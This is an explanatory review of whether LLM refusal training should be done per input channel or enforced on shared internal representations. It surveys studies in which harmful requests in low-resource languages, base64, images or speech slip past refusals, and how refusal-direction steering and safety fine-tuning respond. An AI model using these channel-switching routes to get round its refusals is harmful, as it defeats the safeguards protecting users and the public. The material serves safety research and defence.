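# Should AI safety be trained for each input channel or enforced on a shared internal representation?

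## Input channels, safety training and internal representations

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer ordinary questions and refuse dangerous ones, such as a request for bomb-building instructions. That request can reach a model in at least five forms. A user can type it in English, in Yoruba (a West African language with little text available for training), or in base64, a standard code that rewrites any text as a string of letters and digits. The user can also submit a picture of the words or speak them aloud. Each form is an input channel, and the request means the same thing in all of them. Models often refuse it in English but comply in another channel.

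Developers have two basic ways to close that gap. In channel training, they collect harmful requests in every channel, including Yoruba text, base64, pictures and recordings, and train the model to refuse them there. In a shared-representation defence, they attach one safeguard to the model's internal representations. If the model turns the English sentence and the spoken sentence into similar internal numbers because they mean the same thing, developers can expect a safeguard on those numbers to cover every channel that leads to them. This takes less work than channel training, which assumes little about the model, but it depends on the model representing the same meaning similarly across channels, which may hold for one channel and fail for another.

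### How different inputs end up in one network

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every token's position. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that many safety researchers use, has 28 layers, and each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers.

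Two components in each layer add to the vector at each position. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the last word can reflect the words before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) writes the attention component's addition at layer ℓ as *a* and the MLP's as *m*, so the vector *x* that enters the layer leaves it as *x* + *a* + *m*. Because the layers only add, a researcher can measure how much each component contributed to a later refusal.

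English, Yoruba and base64 all enter through the tokenizer, but it splits some languages into more tokens than others. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs about one token for the equivalent of an English word in Mandarin and about eight in Telugu, a major language of southern India. The meaning of a Telugu request is therefore spread over many small fragments, which the model's layers have to combine.

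A multimodal model, meaning a language model that also takes images, video or audio, has an encoder that turns a picture into vectors. A connector then maps those vectors into the same space as the word vectors, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *MMAligner*. From that point the same layers process both. Models that take speech commonly have an audio encoder in the same place. A shared safeguard is conceivable because every channel feeds into the same layers. But inputs with the same meaning don't necessarily produce similar activations there. The shared concept space consists of the layers where they do, and how far it extends is an empirical question. The best evidence so far is for languages.

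### Learning to refuse, and measuring refusal

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which enables it to continue almost any document, including harmful ones. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, some of which contain refusals. They also have a person, or another AI model working from written principles, pick the better of two answers, and then train the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), refusal in language models comes from preference-based methods of this kind. In its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes hiring workers for preference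 selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

To study what post-training changes inside a model, Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after post-training. They fitted probes, small classifiers that read activations, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes already worked before post-training, which did not systematically improve their performance. The MLPs changed much more. In all 18 pairs, they came to favour refusal words more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and the median share of this effect that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Post-training seems mainly to attach a response to a distinction that the activations already contained. This is encouraging for the shared design, although a probe can find information that the model itself never uses.

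Researchers usually measure safety by the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, called the attack success rate or compliance rate. A model that refuses everything scores zero on this measure, so it should be read alongside the rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic reports the two together. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) combines the two into one score by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones, so a model can't raise its score by refusing everything.

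### Mismatched generalization

The idea that refusal lags behind ability goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why users could get the chatbots of spring 2023 to drop their refusals. The first, competing objectives, arises when a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, which can happen in plain English. The second, mismatched generalization, concerns channels. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so the model acquires skills that no safety example covered. When a harmful request relies on such a skill, the model can answer it but hasn't learned to refuse. The paper's clearest example is Base64. Large models apparently learn to read it during pretraining, but safety training probably contained nothing so unnatural.

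Each new skill a model gains may open another safety gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in base64, but the more capable GPT-4 could, and it sometimes followed harmful ones. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard. A filter that cannot read base64, for example, will not catch a harmful request written in it.

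*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* reports tests on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed, but for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test set, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. Training safety for each input channel looks open to a similar problem, in that patching one weakness can leave others. The parallel is loose, because role play is a way of framing a request and not an input channel.

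These findings concern 2023 models, and the success rates are long out of date. The explanation was also partly conjecture, because Wei and colleagues had to infer what was missing from safety data that the companies did not publish. But gaps between channels have persisted. Zhang and colleagues gave two much newer commercial models the same harmful requests, once as text and once as text with an image. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83% of the text versions and 57% of the image versions, while Gemini-3-Flash refused 69% and 47%.

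### Understanding, registering and acting

Mismatched generalization may explain why a model fails to refuse harmful requests in a channel, but not where inside the model the failure occurs. A refusal can be divided into three steps. The model's activations must represent what the request asks for, they must differ from those on harmless requests because the request is harmful, and that difference must lead the model to refuse. Any one of these steps can fail while the others work.

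A model can appear safe because it fails to understand a harmful request. When Wei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo harmful requests in base64, they labelled 91% of the outcomes "unclear", meaning neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary languages. It tested four small open models that fetched a web page and then answered, under instructions to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Of the non-harmful answers it audited, only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while another 51.5% either cited difficulty with the language or failed to do the task. An attack success rate counts all of these answers as safe, but a more fluent model might well lose this accidental protection.

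Failures at the later steps are harder to tell apart from the model's answers alone. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, examined 200 cases in which the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had failed to treat a picture and a harmless-looking question as a dangerous combination. In 37% of them, the answer ignored the risky content in the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to that content but raised no safety concern. For example, when a user asked for tips on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", the model correctly identified a firearm and then gave general advice. That answer doesn't show whether the model failed to recognize the danger or recognized it and answered anyway.

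Researchers average one layer's activations over a set of harmful requests, average them again over a set of harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in activation space. If v is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation for a new request, the dot product h · v measures how far the request lies toward the harmful side. Models refuse most harmful requests in plain English, so this direction also tracks whether the model will refuse, and it is commonly called the refusal direction.

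That name covers two things, harmfulness and refusal, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, even when the model goes on to accept it. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they cluster by whether the model refuses. To test causation, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm, and changed the activations while the model ran (steering). Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though that direction makes models refuse harmless instructions. Whether a model refuses an instruction therefore doesn't always match whether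 it registers the instruction as harmful.

The harm and refusal signals are more closely linked in some models than in others. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), steering Qwen2.5 and Mistral toward a harmful reading of ambiguous prompts almost always led to refusal. But without the attention components that carry the refusal signal, even very large increases in the harm signal produced no refusal. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harm and refusal directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposes that some successful attacks work by suppressing the refusal signal there while the harm signal remains.

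Researchers disagree about whether safety training fails in some languages because models don't register that a request is harmful or because they register it and don't act on it. Aziz and colleagues tested three models in 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages with plenty of web text to 43.9% in those with very little. A harmfulness direction computed from the languages with plenty of text still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, so they concluded that in many of these failures the model registers the harm but doesn't act on it. Balani and Panda object that the harmless requests in such tests are too easy to separate, because they differ from the harmful ones in wording as well as in meaning. When they substituted harmless requests that sound dangerous, the separation score for Amharic dropped from 0.977 to 0.561, where 0.5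 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, while the score for English barely moved. On that evidence, models also fail to register harm in at least some languages.

### What each design predicts

Safety training for each channel can be expected to fail, at least partly, on channels it leaves out. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) gives this prediction some support. In that paper, safety training only on languages with plenty of data consistently did worse than a version that added data in the weaker languages. But the models that Aziz and colleagues tested still refused more than two in five harmful requests in languages that probably made up little of their safety training, so some refusal carries over. The larger worry is that training cannot cover every channel, because anyone can make up a new code.

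A shared-representation defence should fail wherever a channel does not reach the shared concept space, but inputs can also reach that space without triggering refusal. Zhang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from text alone and then pushed the activations of harmless image inputs along it. Four open multimodal models then refused between 68% and 92% of these inputs, while an equally strong push in an unrelated direction had much less effect. The refusal mechanism evidently works on images, but harmful image inputs tend to fall short of the point where it activates. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests lay beyond that point, compared with 43% of their image versions.

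Misplacement can also make a model refuse safe inputs. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a defence that strengthens text-derived refusal directions when a model receives images or video. The defence improved safety, but misalignment between text and visual inputs also made the models more likely to refuse safe inputs. Correcting for the average shift between them reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

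What either design can repair depends on which of the three steps fails. If a model represents the harm internally but does not act on it, a shared safeguard can use that signal. If the model does not represent the harm in some channel, the safeguard has no signal to use, and training in that channel seems hard to avoid. Some methods mix the two designs. Aziz and colleagues set the threshold of their shared-representation method with up to 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and Zhang and colleagues estimated a separate refusal threshold for images. The cleanest test of a shared safeguard therefore uses a channel that its developers kept out of both training and calibration, and includes harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

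## How models represent the same meaning across channels

A shared safeguard depends on inputs with the same meaning producing similar activations somewhere in the network, and many researchers think this happens in the middle layers. In their view, the early layers combine tokens into a representation of meaning, the middle layers process it in a form that keeps little information about the input's language or format, and the last layers turn the result into words of a particular language. The evidence is strong for widely spoken languages, mixed for images and sound, and weak for codes such as base64. Nearly all of it comes from tasks like translation and question answering, so it is only indirect evidence about refusal.

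### English as an internal pivot

About 90% of the text that Meta used to train its Llama-2 models was in English, yet the models also work in other languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models use English as an intermediate step even when the prompt contains none. A model normally multiplies its last layer's activation by a fixed matrix to score each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activation to show which token would score highest if the model ended at that layer.

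Each prompt had only one sensible next word. In the translation task, a prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* (flower), for the model to translate. In the first 40 of the largest Llama-2 model's 80 layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. The English word was more likely in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten. The smaller models showed a similar pattern, as did tests in German, French and Russian.

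Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to other words because so much of the training data was English. The logit lens doesn't establish that Llama-2 translates the prompt into English and back, because much of each middle-layer activation lay in directions that hardly affect the next token, and the lens cannot detect what those directions encode. If a model translated every request into English, refusal learned in English should apply to any language it could translate. But if its concepts only lean toward English, a Yoruba request may end up close to its English version or some distance away, so the refusal may not carry over.

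### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that models use one shared space for languages, computer code, images and sound. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which one brain region combines meaning from sight, hearing and other sources. Their test uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If x is an English sentence, y its Chinese translation and z an unrelated Chinese sentence, the hypothesis predicts that

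cos(h(x), h(y)) > cos(h(x), h(z)),

where h is the activation at a given layer. The comparison with z is needed because a raw similarity of, say, 0.6 is hard to interpret when vectors have thousands of dimensions.

Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 professionally translated English and Chinese sentence pairs through four models. Translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama-3, which was trained mostly on English, read Chinese text, the logit lens again showed activations closer to English words. But in Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, English text produced middle-layer activations closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training data had no dominant language, showed no clear internal language, yet translations still had similar activations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*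 (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and found that shared representations formed even without a dominant language. The bias towards English therefore seems to come from the training data, and shared representations do not seem to require it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, which breaks activations down into components, called features, that researchers can interpret as concepts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active. Those features triggered one for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. If that trend continues, shared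 safeguards may suit stronger models better. However, all three languages have plenty of training text, and Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts.

Wu and colleagues compared 1,000 photographs with their captions in two multimodal models, and 1,000 ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking" in a third. Matching pairs were again more similar than mismatched ones. Individual image patches matched words only loosely. When one model received an image of a single plain colour, the token closest to a patch's activation, out of the whole vocabulary, was the right colour word at most a little over 20% of the time.

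Similar activations could be a by-product of training that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also changed activations while the models ran. They subtracted Llama-3's activation for "Bad" from its activation for "Good" and added the difference while the model continued Spanish or Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, and English words worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones. In the image model Chameleon, they replaced the activations for one colour with the vector for another colour's English name, and the model tended to report the new colour. English words for animals also changed how an audio model classified animal sounds. These experiments are the best support for a shared safeguard because they show that later layers respond to the same change whatever the input channel. However, they covered only mood, colour and animals, and a model may handle refusal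 differently.

### Measuring alignment with the U-Score

To attach a safeguard to the shared concept space, a developer needs to know which layers it occupies. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, introduced the Universality Score, or U-Score, to choose a layer for a harm classifier. They average a model's activations over all the tokens of an input, which leaves one vector per input at each layer. If eᵢ is the vector for the i-th English sentence and lᵢ the vector for its translation, then

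U-Score = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j.

The U-Score is the average similarity of matched pairs minus the average similarity of mismatched pairs. For example, two English sentences and their Spanish translations form two matched pairs and two mismatched pairs. If the matched pairs have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 (average 0.75) and the mismatched pairs have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 (average 0.25), the U-Score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In another layer, all the vectors might point in nearly the same direction, with matched pairs averaging 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.93. The raw similarity would be high, but the U-Score would be only 0.02 because the layer barely distinguishes a translation from an unrelated sentence.

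Verma and colleagues computed the score at every layer of three models. For languages, they used sentences in 53 natural languages from Flores200, a collection of translations. For images, they used captions written by the model they were testing, and for speech, they used recordings with transcripts.

| Inputs compared | Model | Layer with the highest U-Score | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and other natural languages | Llama 3.3 70B | 57 of 81 | 70% |
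| Images and captions | Molmo-7B | 22 of 28 | 79% |
| Speech and transcripts | LLaMA-Omni 8B | 21 of 32 | 66% |

These layers lie well past the midpoint, although researchers usually call them "middle layers". Each row comes from a different model and a different set of inputs, so the results don't identify one place where all channels align. A peak shows only where a model aligns two channels best, and even there the alignment may be poor. The language score is also an average, so good alignment in Spanish could hide poor alignment in Yoruba.

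Verma and colleagues also translated the sentences into 20 artificial codes, including base64 and ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. The U-Score was much lower for these than for natural languages, which suggests that Llama 3.3 70B mostly fails to represent the meaning of encoded text in a form it shares with English. The average could hide a few codes that the model reads well. The model might also recover the meaning only at the last few tokens, in which case averaging over the whole input would dilute it. Even so, a safeguard on the shared layers has much less information about a request's meaning when the request arrives in code.

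### Models without separate encoders

Two open models from 2026, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small, lack the separate image and sound encoders that most multimodal models use. Patches of pixels and short slices of sound go almost directly into the same layers as text. The modalities can interact from the first layer, so they might share a representation earlier than in models with separate encoders.

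*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the early layers of models without encoders learn to do the encoders' work, processing each channel largely separately. The researchers paired 1,000 speech recordings with different prompts and pictures. In Gemma, the prompts and pictures hardly affected the activations for the speech until layer 12 of 48. The researchers also ran a question, a picture and a recording through each model separately up to a chosen layer and joined them there. On 1,142 questions that require both the picture and the recording, joining them as late as layer 12 did little harm to accuracy. Joining them later reduced accuracy, in Gemma's case eventually to the level of guessing.

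In both models, speech activations most resembled speech sounds at layers 7 and 8 and individual words at layer 9. Their resemblance to sentence meaning began to grow only at layer 10. A safeguard on an earlier layer would therefore have little information for detecting harmful spoken requests, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on the whole sentence rather than a single word.

Models may process other sounds differently from speech. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, gave Gemma 4 12B images and sounds of the same 31 things, such as a cow or a siren, and trained a probe at each layer to identify them. For images, the probe's accuracy rose from 8.4% at the input to 95.5% at layer 21. For sounds, it reached 87.7% at layer 6 and then fell to 36.1% by the last layer. The image activations also aligned briefly with the directions the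 model uses for language, while the sound activations did not. Harwath and colleagues, by contrast, found that sentence meaning in speech stayed readable through the later layers. The results are compatible, since speech contains language and a siren does not, but they suggest that knowing an input is audio isn't enough to tell whether it reaches the shared space.

### A persistent gap between modalities

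A model's middle layers may represent meaning in a common form, but their activations still differ clearly by input modality. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave three models the same multiple-choice questions with either a sound or a picture. Just before the model answered, a probe could identify almost perfectly which of the two it had received.

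Two modalities can occupy different regions of a model's activation space and still share directions within them. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) examines UniAR, a model that produces both text and images. After the midpoint between the average text activation and the average image activation was subtracted, randomly chosen text and image activations had a negative cosine similarity on average, so the two modalities lie on opposite sides of that midpoint. Yet a direction computed from sharp and blurred images also worked for steering text, without any changes. Steering can therefore work across modalities, but a fixed threshold for harm may fail because of the modality offset, the constant shift between the regions.

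Image and text activations can also score as highly similar without sharing meaning. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) tested 13 models by replacing the vectors for each image with random noise of the same length. Accuracy on questions about the images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four common measures of similarity between image and text activations did not reliably distinguish the noise from the real images. This was largely because the final matrices of the models' MLPs amplify some directions more than others. Image and text vectors pass through the same matrices, so both drift toward those directions whether or not they share any meaning.

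The U-Score should be less vulnerable to this problem. A direction common to all inputs raises the similarity of matched and mismatched pairs alike, so subtracting the mismatched similarity removes most of its effect, and pure noise should score close to zero. Wu and colleagues' comparison with unrelated sentences should be less vulnerable for the same reason. Claims of a shared space based on raw similarity deserve more suspicion.

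### From similar activations to the same safety behaviour

A high U-Score shows that a model represents ordinary content similarly in two channels, but not that the harm signal is equally strong in both. Cosine similarity covers all of an activation's thousands of dimensions, whereas harm may depend on only a few. Suppose an English request and its translation have activations of length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63. The U-Score doesn't measure how much of that difference lies along the refusal direction. If the difference were random, very little of it would. In the worst case all of it would, and the translation could land on the harmless side while the English version stayed on the harmful one.

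Refusal may also depend on layers and tokens other than those the U-Score measures. Scores peaked about two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through the three models. In the models that Weng and colleagues studied, the push toward refusal words came mostly from the last quarter of the layers, where language-specific output also forms. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but some of the refusal response probably forms after the layers with the highest scores. The U-Score also averages over the whole input, while Zhao and colleagues found the signals for harm and refusal at particular tokens near the end of the prompt. Two requests could match well on average but differ at those tokens.

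In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether aligned activations lead to the same behaviour by giving models the same questions as text and as speech. The test covered question answering, not refusal. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% from text and 59.9% from speech on one set of reasoning problems. The difference was greatest on puzzles about who is telling the truth, where accuracy fell from 89.6% to 52.0%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Yet speech and text activations were well aligned in the middle layers, more so than in a control that shuffled the text positions. They diverged in later layers. On 233 problems that the model solved only from text, the correct answer's lead in probability over its rival in the last six layers was on average 0.135 larger for text than for speech. MiniCPM-o, another speech model,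 also showed alignment in the middle layers and divergence later. In Qwen2-Audio the alignment itself was weak, which would be a different problem for a safeguard that relied on it.

Other work finds information that is present inside a model but has too little effect on its output. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), which tested seven models that take images and sound, probes for misleading inputs were 5.6 to 12.6 percentage points less accurate at the last layer than at their best layer. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that image and sound activations are less aligned with the answer than text activations and receive less attention. The models performed better when they first described the input in words. A similar safety failure would be a model that internally represents a spoken request as harmful but answers it anyway.

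Cho and Park found two directions in a model's activations that helped predict whether it would answer the audio and image versions of a question differently. However, shifting the activations along these directions changed the answers no more than shifting them in random directions did. They also found three other directions from which a probe could read the model's chosen answer. Shifting the activations for one version along these three made the two answers disagree, while shifting both versions equally mostly left them in agreement. So a developer who finds a harm signal that looks the same in every channel would still need to change it in each channel and check whether the model starts or stops refusing.

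## Safety training one channel at a time

Training each channel separately can work even if the model represents a Telugu request nothing like its English version, as long as Telugu examples are available and the model can learn from them. This approach has often worked with surprisingly little data for images and widely used languages, but the results are much worse for languages with little available text.

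### Building the training data

Developers usually start with harmful requests in English, because most safety data is in English. To cover another language, they translate that data. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), for example, translated 802 English requests and their safe answers into languages such as Chinese, Bengali and Thai. For speech, developers can run the requests through text-to-speech software, as *SARSteer* (2025) did. Images take more work, because someone has to find or generate pictures that convey part of the harmful request.

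The model also needs examples of good answers. In supervised fine-tuning, each request comes with one good answer, and training makes that answer more likely. In preference training, each request x comes with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀ is that probability before training, β is a constant that sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of a harmful answer, the loss falls to about 0.626. DPO therefore penalizes the harmful answer directly, whereas supervised fine-tuning only promotes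 the refusal.

A model that sees only harmful requests during this training tends to refuse too much. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal et al., 2024) measured this effect with VLGuard, its safety dataset of images and text. Before training, the image model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Training on the safety data alone reduced that to 41.6%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised it to about 81%, whether those examples included images or only text. But the test questions were all text, so the test didn't measure how often the model refused harmless pictures.

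The choice of harmless examples matters for evaluation too. *SARSteer* paired each harmful spoken request with a closely worded safe one, because ordinary harmless test sets often miss over-refusal on borderline requests. Balani and Panda pointed out the same problem in tests of harm detection across languages.

### Safety tuning in many languages

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, greatly reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers by fine-tuning it on only 500 examples. They had ChatGPT write 50 examples in English, 15 with harmful requests and 35 with ordinary ones, and translate them into nine other languages. Across the nine languages, the share of unsafe answers fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. When the researchers combined the harmful requests with a separate attack prompt, the share fell only from 80.92% to 60.00%.

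As Deng and colleagues raised the proportion of harmful requests in the training data, the model became safer but less accurate on general reasoning questions. They suspected that the refusals were too short and formulaic to teach the model much. They trained the model on every language they tested, so the experiment provides no evidence about languages left out of training.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Language Barrier* that safety training reduced harmful answers far less in languages with little text. They translated an English safety dataset and trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on it in several languages at once. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of relevant answers that were harmful from 77.4% to 57.4% in five high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu.

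Shen and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate reward model learns from preference pairs to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The results, 66.0% and 78.0%, were worse than those of the fine-tuned model they had started from. The reward model was probably the cause. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages, but its 49.4% in low-resource ones was no better than chance, so it provided almost no useful training signal in languages such as Hausa and Igbo.

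Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining, which included too little text in these languages for later training to build on. Their test of this idea is weak. When they repeated the fine-tuning on a version of Llama-2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change. Bad translation is another possible cause, since the training examples came from a fairly small translation model that may have garbled some of the Kamba or Igbo.

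The same unevenness appears in a newer model. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested it in ten languages on PKU-SafeRLHF and on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate. Supervised fine-tuning changed the attack success rate as follows.

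| Language | In the training data | MultiJail, before and after | PKU-SafeRLHF, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7% → 3.8% | 13.4% → 9.2% |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2% → 8.9% | 21.8% → 22.6% |
| Korean | No | 13.3% → 5.7% | 15.4% → 7.2% |
| Thai | No | 9.5% → 2.5% | 12.2% → 5.4% |
| Javanese | No | 19.7% → 35.9% | 18.0% → 16.6% |
| Swahili | No | 94.9% → 96.2% | 97.2% → 97.0% |

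Korean and Thai improved about as much as Arabic without any training examples of their own. Bengali had training examples but improved on only one of the two tests. Javanese became much less safe on one test and slightly safer on the other, so that change may not be reliable. Swahili barely changed, and six preference-training methods, including DPO, also left it above 94% on both tests. Swahili and Javanese both have little training text, yet their starting rates differ by more than 75 points, so the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation.

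Good answers in Javanese or Swahili are expensive to obtain, so Qin and colleagues propose a training method that doesn't need them. The same model acts as both "teacher" and "student". The teacher receives a harmful request in Javanese, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and reply in Javanese. The student receives only the Javanese request. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so developers need translated requests but no translated answers.

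The first words of a refusal largely determine what follows, so the method gives some tokens more weight than others. Each token's weight is the teacher's confidence multiplied by the student's disagreement. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.1, the weight before normalization is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If the student already gives that token a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045. Qin and colleagues report that the method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and preference training, including in languages they had left out of training. The method still relies on the model being able to write a sensible refusal in Javanese when it can also see the request in English.

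### Safety training for images and speech

VLGuard's training set contains 2,000 images. Zong and colleagues paired each of the 977 harmful images with one instruction, and each of the 1,023 harmless images with one safe and one unsafe instruction, which gave about 3,000 examples. GPT-4 with image input wrote the instructions and answers. Because each harmless image appears with both kinds of instruction, the model can't learn to refuse simply because that image is present.

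Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on these examples took less than an hour on two graphics processors. The share of harmful images that the model answered instead of refusing fell from 72.62% to 0.23%. For unsafe instructions about harmless images, it fell from 87.46% to 0.90%. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, which makes the test easier than real use. But the rate also fell from 90.4% to zero on a separate set of harmful instructions shown as pictures of text.

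Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *SPA-VL*, a much larger dataset of 100,788 examples for preference training. Google's Gemini wrote questions about images from the web, twelve models answered them, and GPT-4V chose the better of two answers. Training a LLaVA model on this data cut unsafe answers to the dataset's own 265 test questions from 44.15% to zero. On an outside benchmark of harmful requests with and without images, the average attack success rate dropped from 20.54% to 0.6%.

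Most of that improvement required only a fraction of the data. With DPO, the unsafe rate was 43.4% with 100 examples, 26.0% with 1,000, 1.9% with 5,000 and 0.4% with 10,000. The labels didn't need to be very clean either, since an automatic classifier rated 11.7% of the *preferred* answers as unsafe. Training the image connector along with the language model reduced the average on the image benchmark from 1.64% to 0.60%, while scores on text-only attacks hardly changed. The difference is small, but it suggests that some of what the model needs to learn about harmful images lies outside the layers that process text.

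Later training can undo some of a model's safety training. Zong and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images, with Vicuna, the text model it was built from. Vicuna answered 9.5% of a set of harmful text-only questions, and LLaVA answered 26.5% of the same set. Some of LLaVA's training data was harmful, but removing the examples that a classifier flagged lowered its figure only to 22.5%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training audio models on harmless recordings can also weaken their refusal of harmful spoken requests. Developers who add a new channel may therefore need to repeat safety training in the old ones.

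### The number of channels

Xiao and colleagues point out that training-based methods such as VLGuard and SPA-VL depend on what their safety data covers. The number of possible channels grows quickly, because a request in any of 53 languages can arrive as typed text, speech or text in a picture, which makes 53 × 3 = 159 combinations. If each needed 2,800 examples, slightly fewer than VLGuard contains, developers would need 445,200 examples. Users can also split a request between two of these combinations, which adds 159 × 158 / 2 = 12,561 pairs.

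The first of these totals is only about four and a half times the size of SPA-VL, which a small research team generated automatically. With 50 examples per language, the number Deng and colleagues used, all 159 combinations would require just 7,950 examples. Quality is a harder problem than quantity, because automatic generation works worst in the languages where it is most needed.

Mixed inputs may also need more data than simple ones. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) converted 972 harmful requests into 24 combinations of text, images, video and audio, producing 23,328 test cases. The paper found that existing safety datasets covered only a few of these combinations, and that models trained on them had trouble with the rest. Converting the training data into more modalities did not fully solve this. The same amount of training data improved safety less for more complex combinations.

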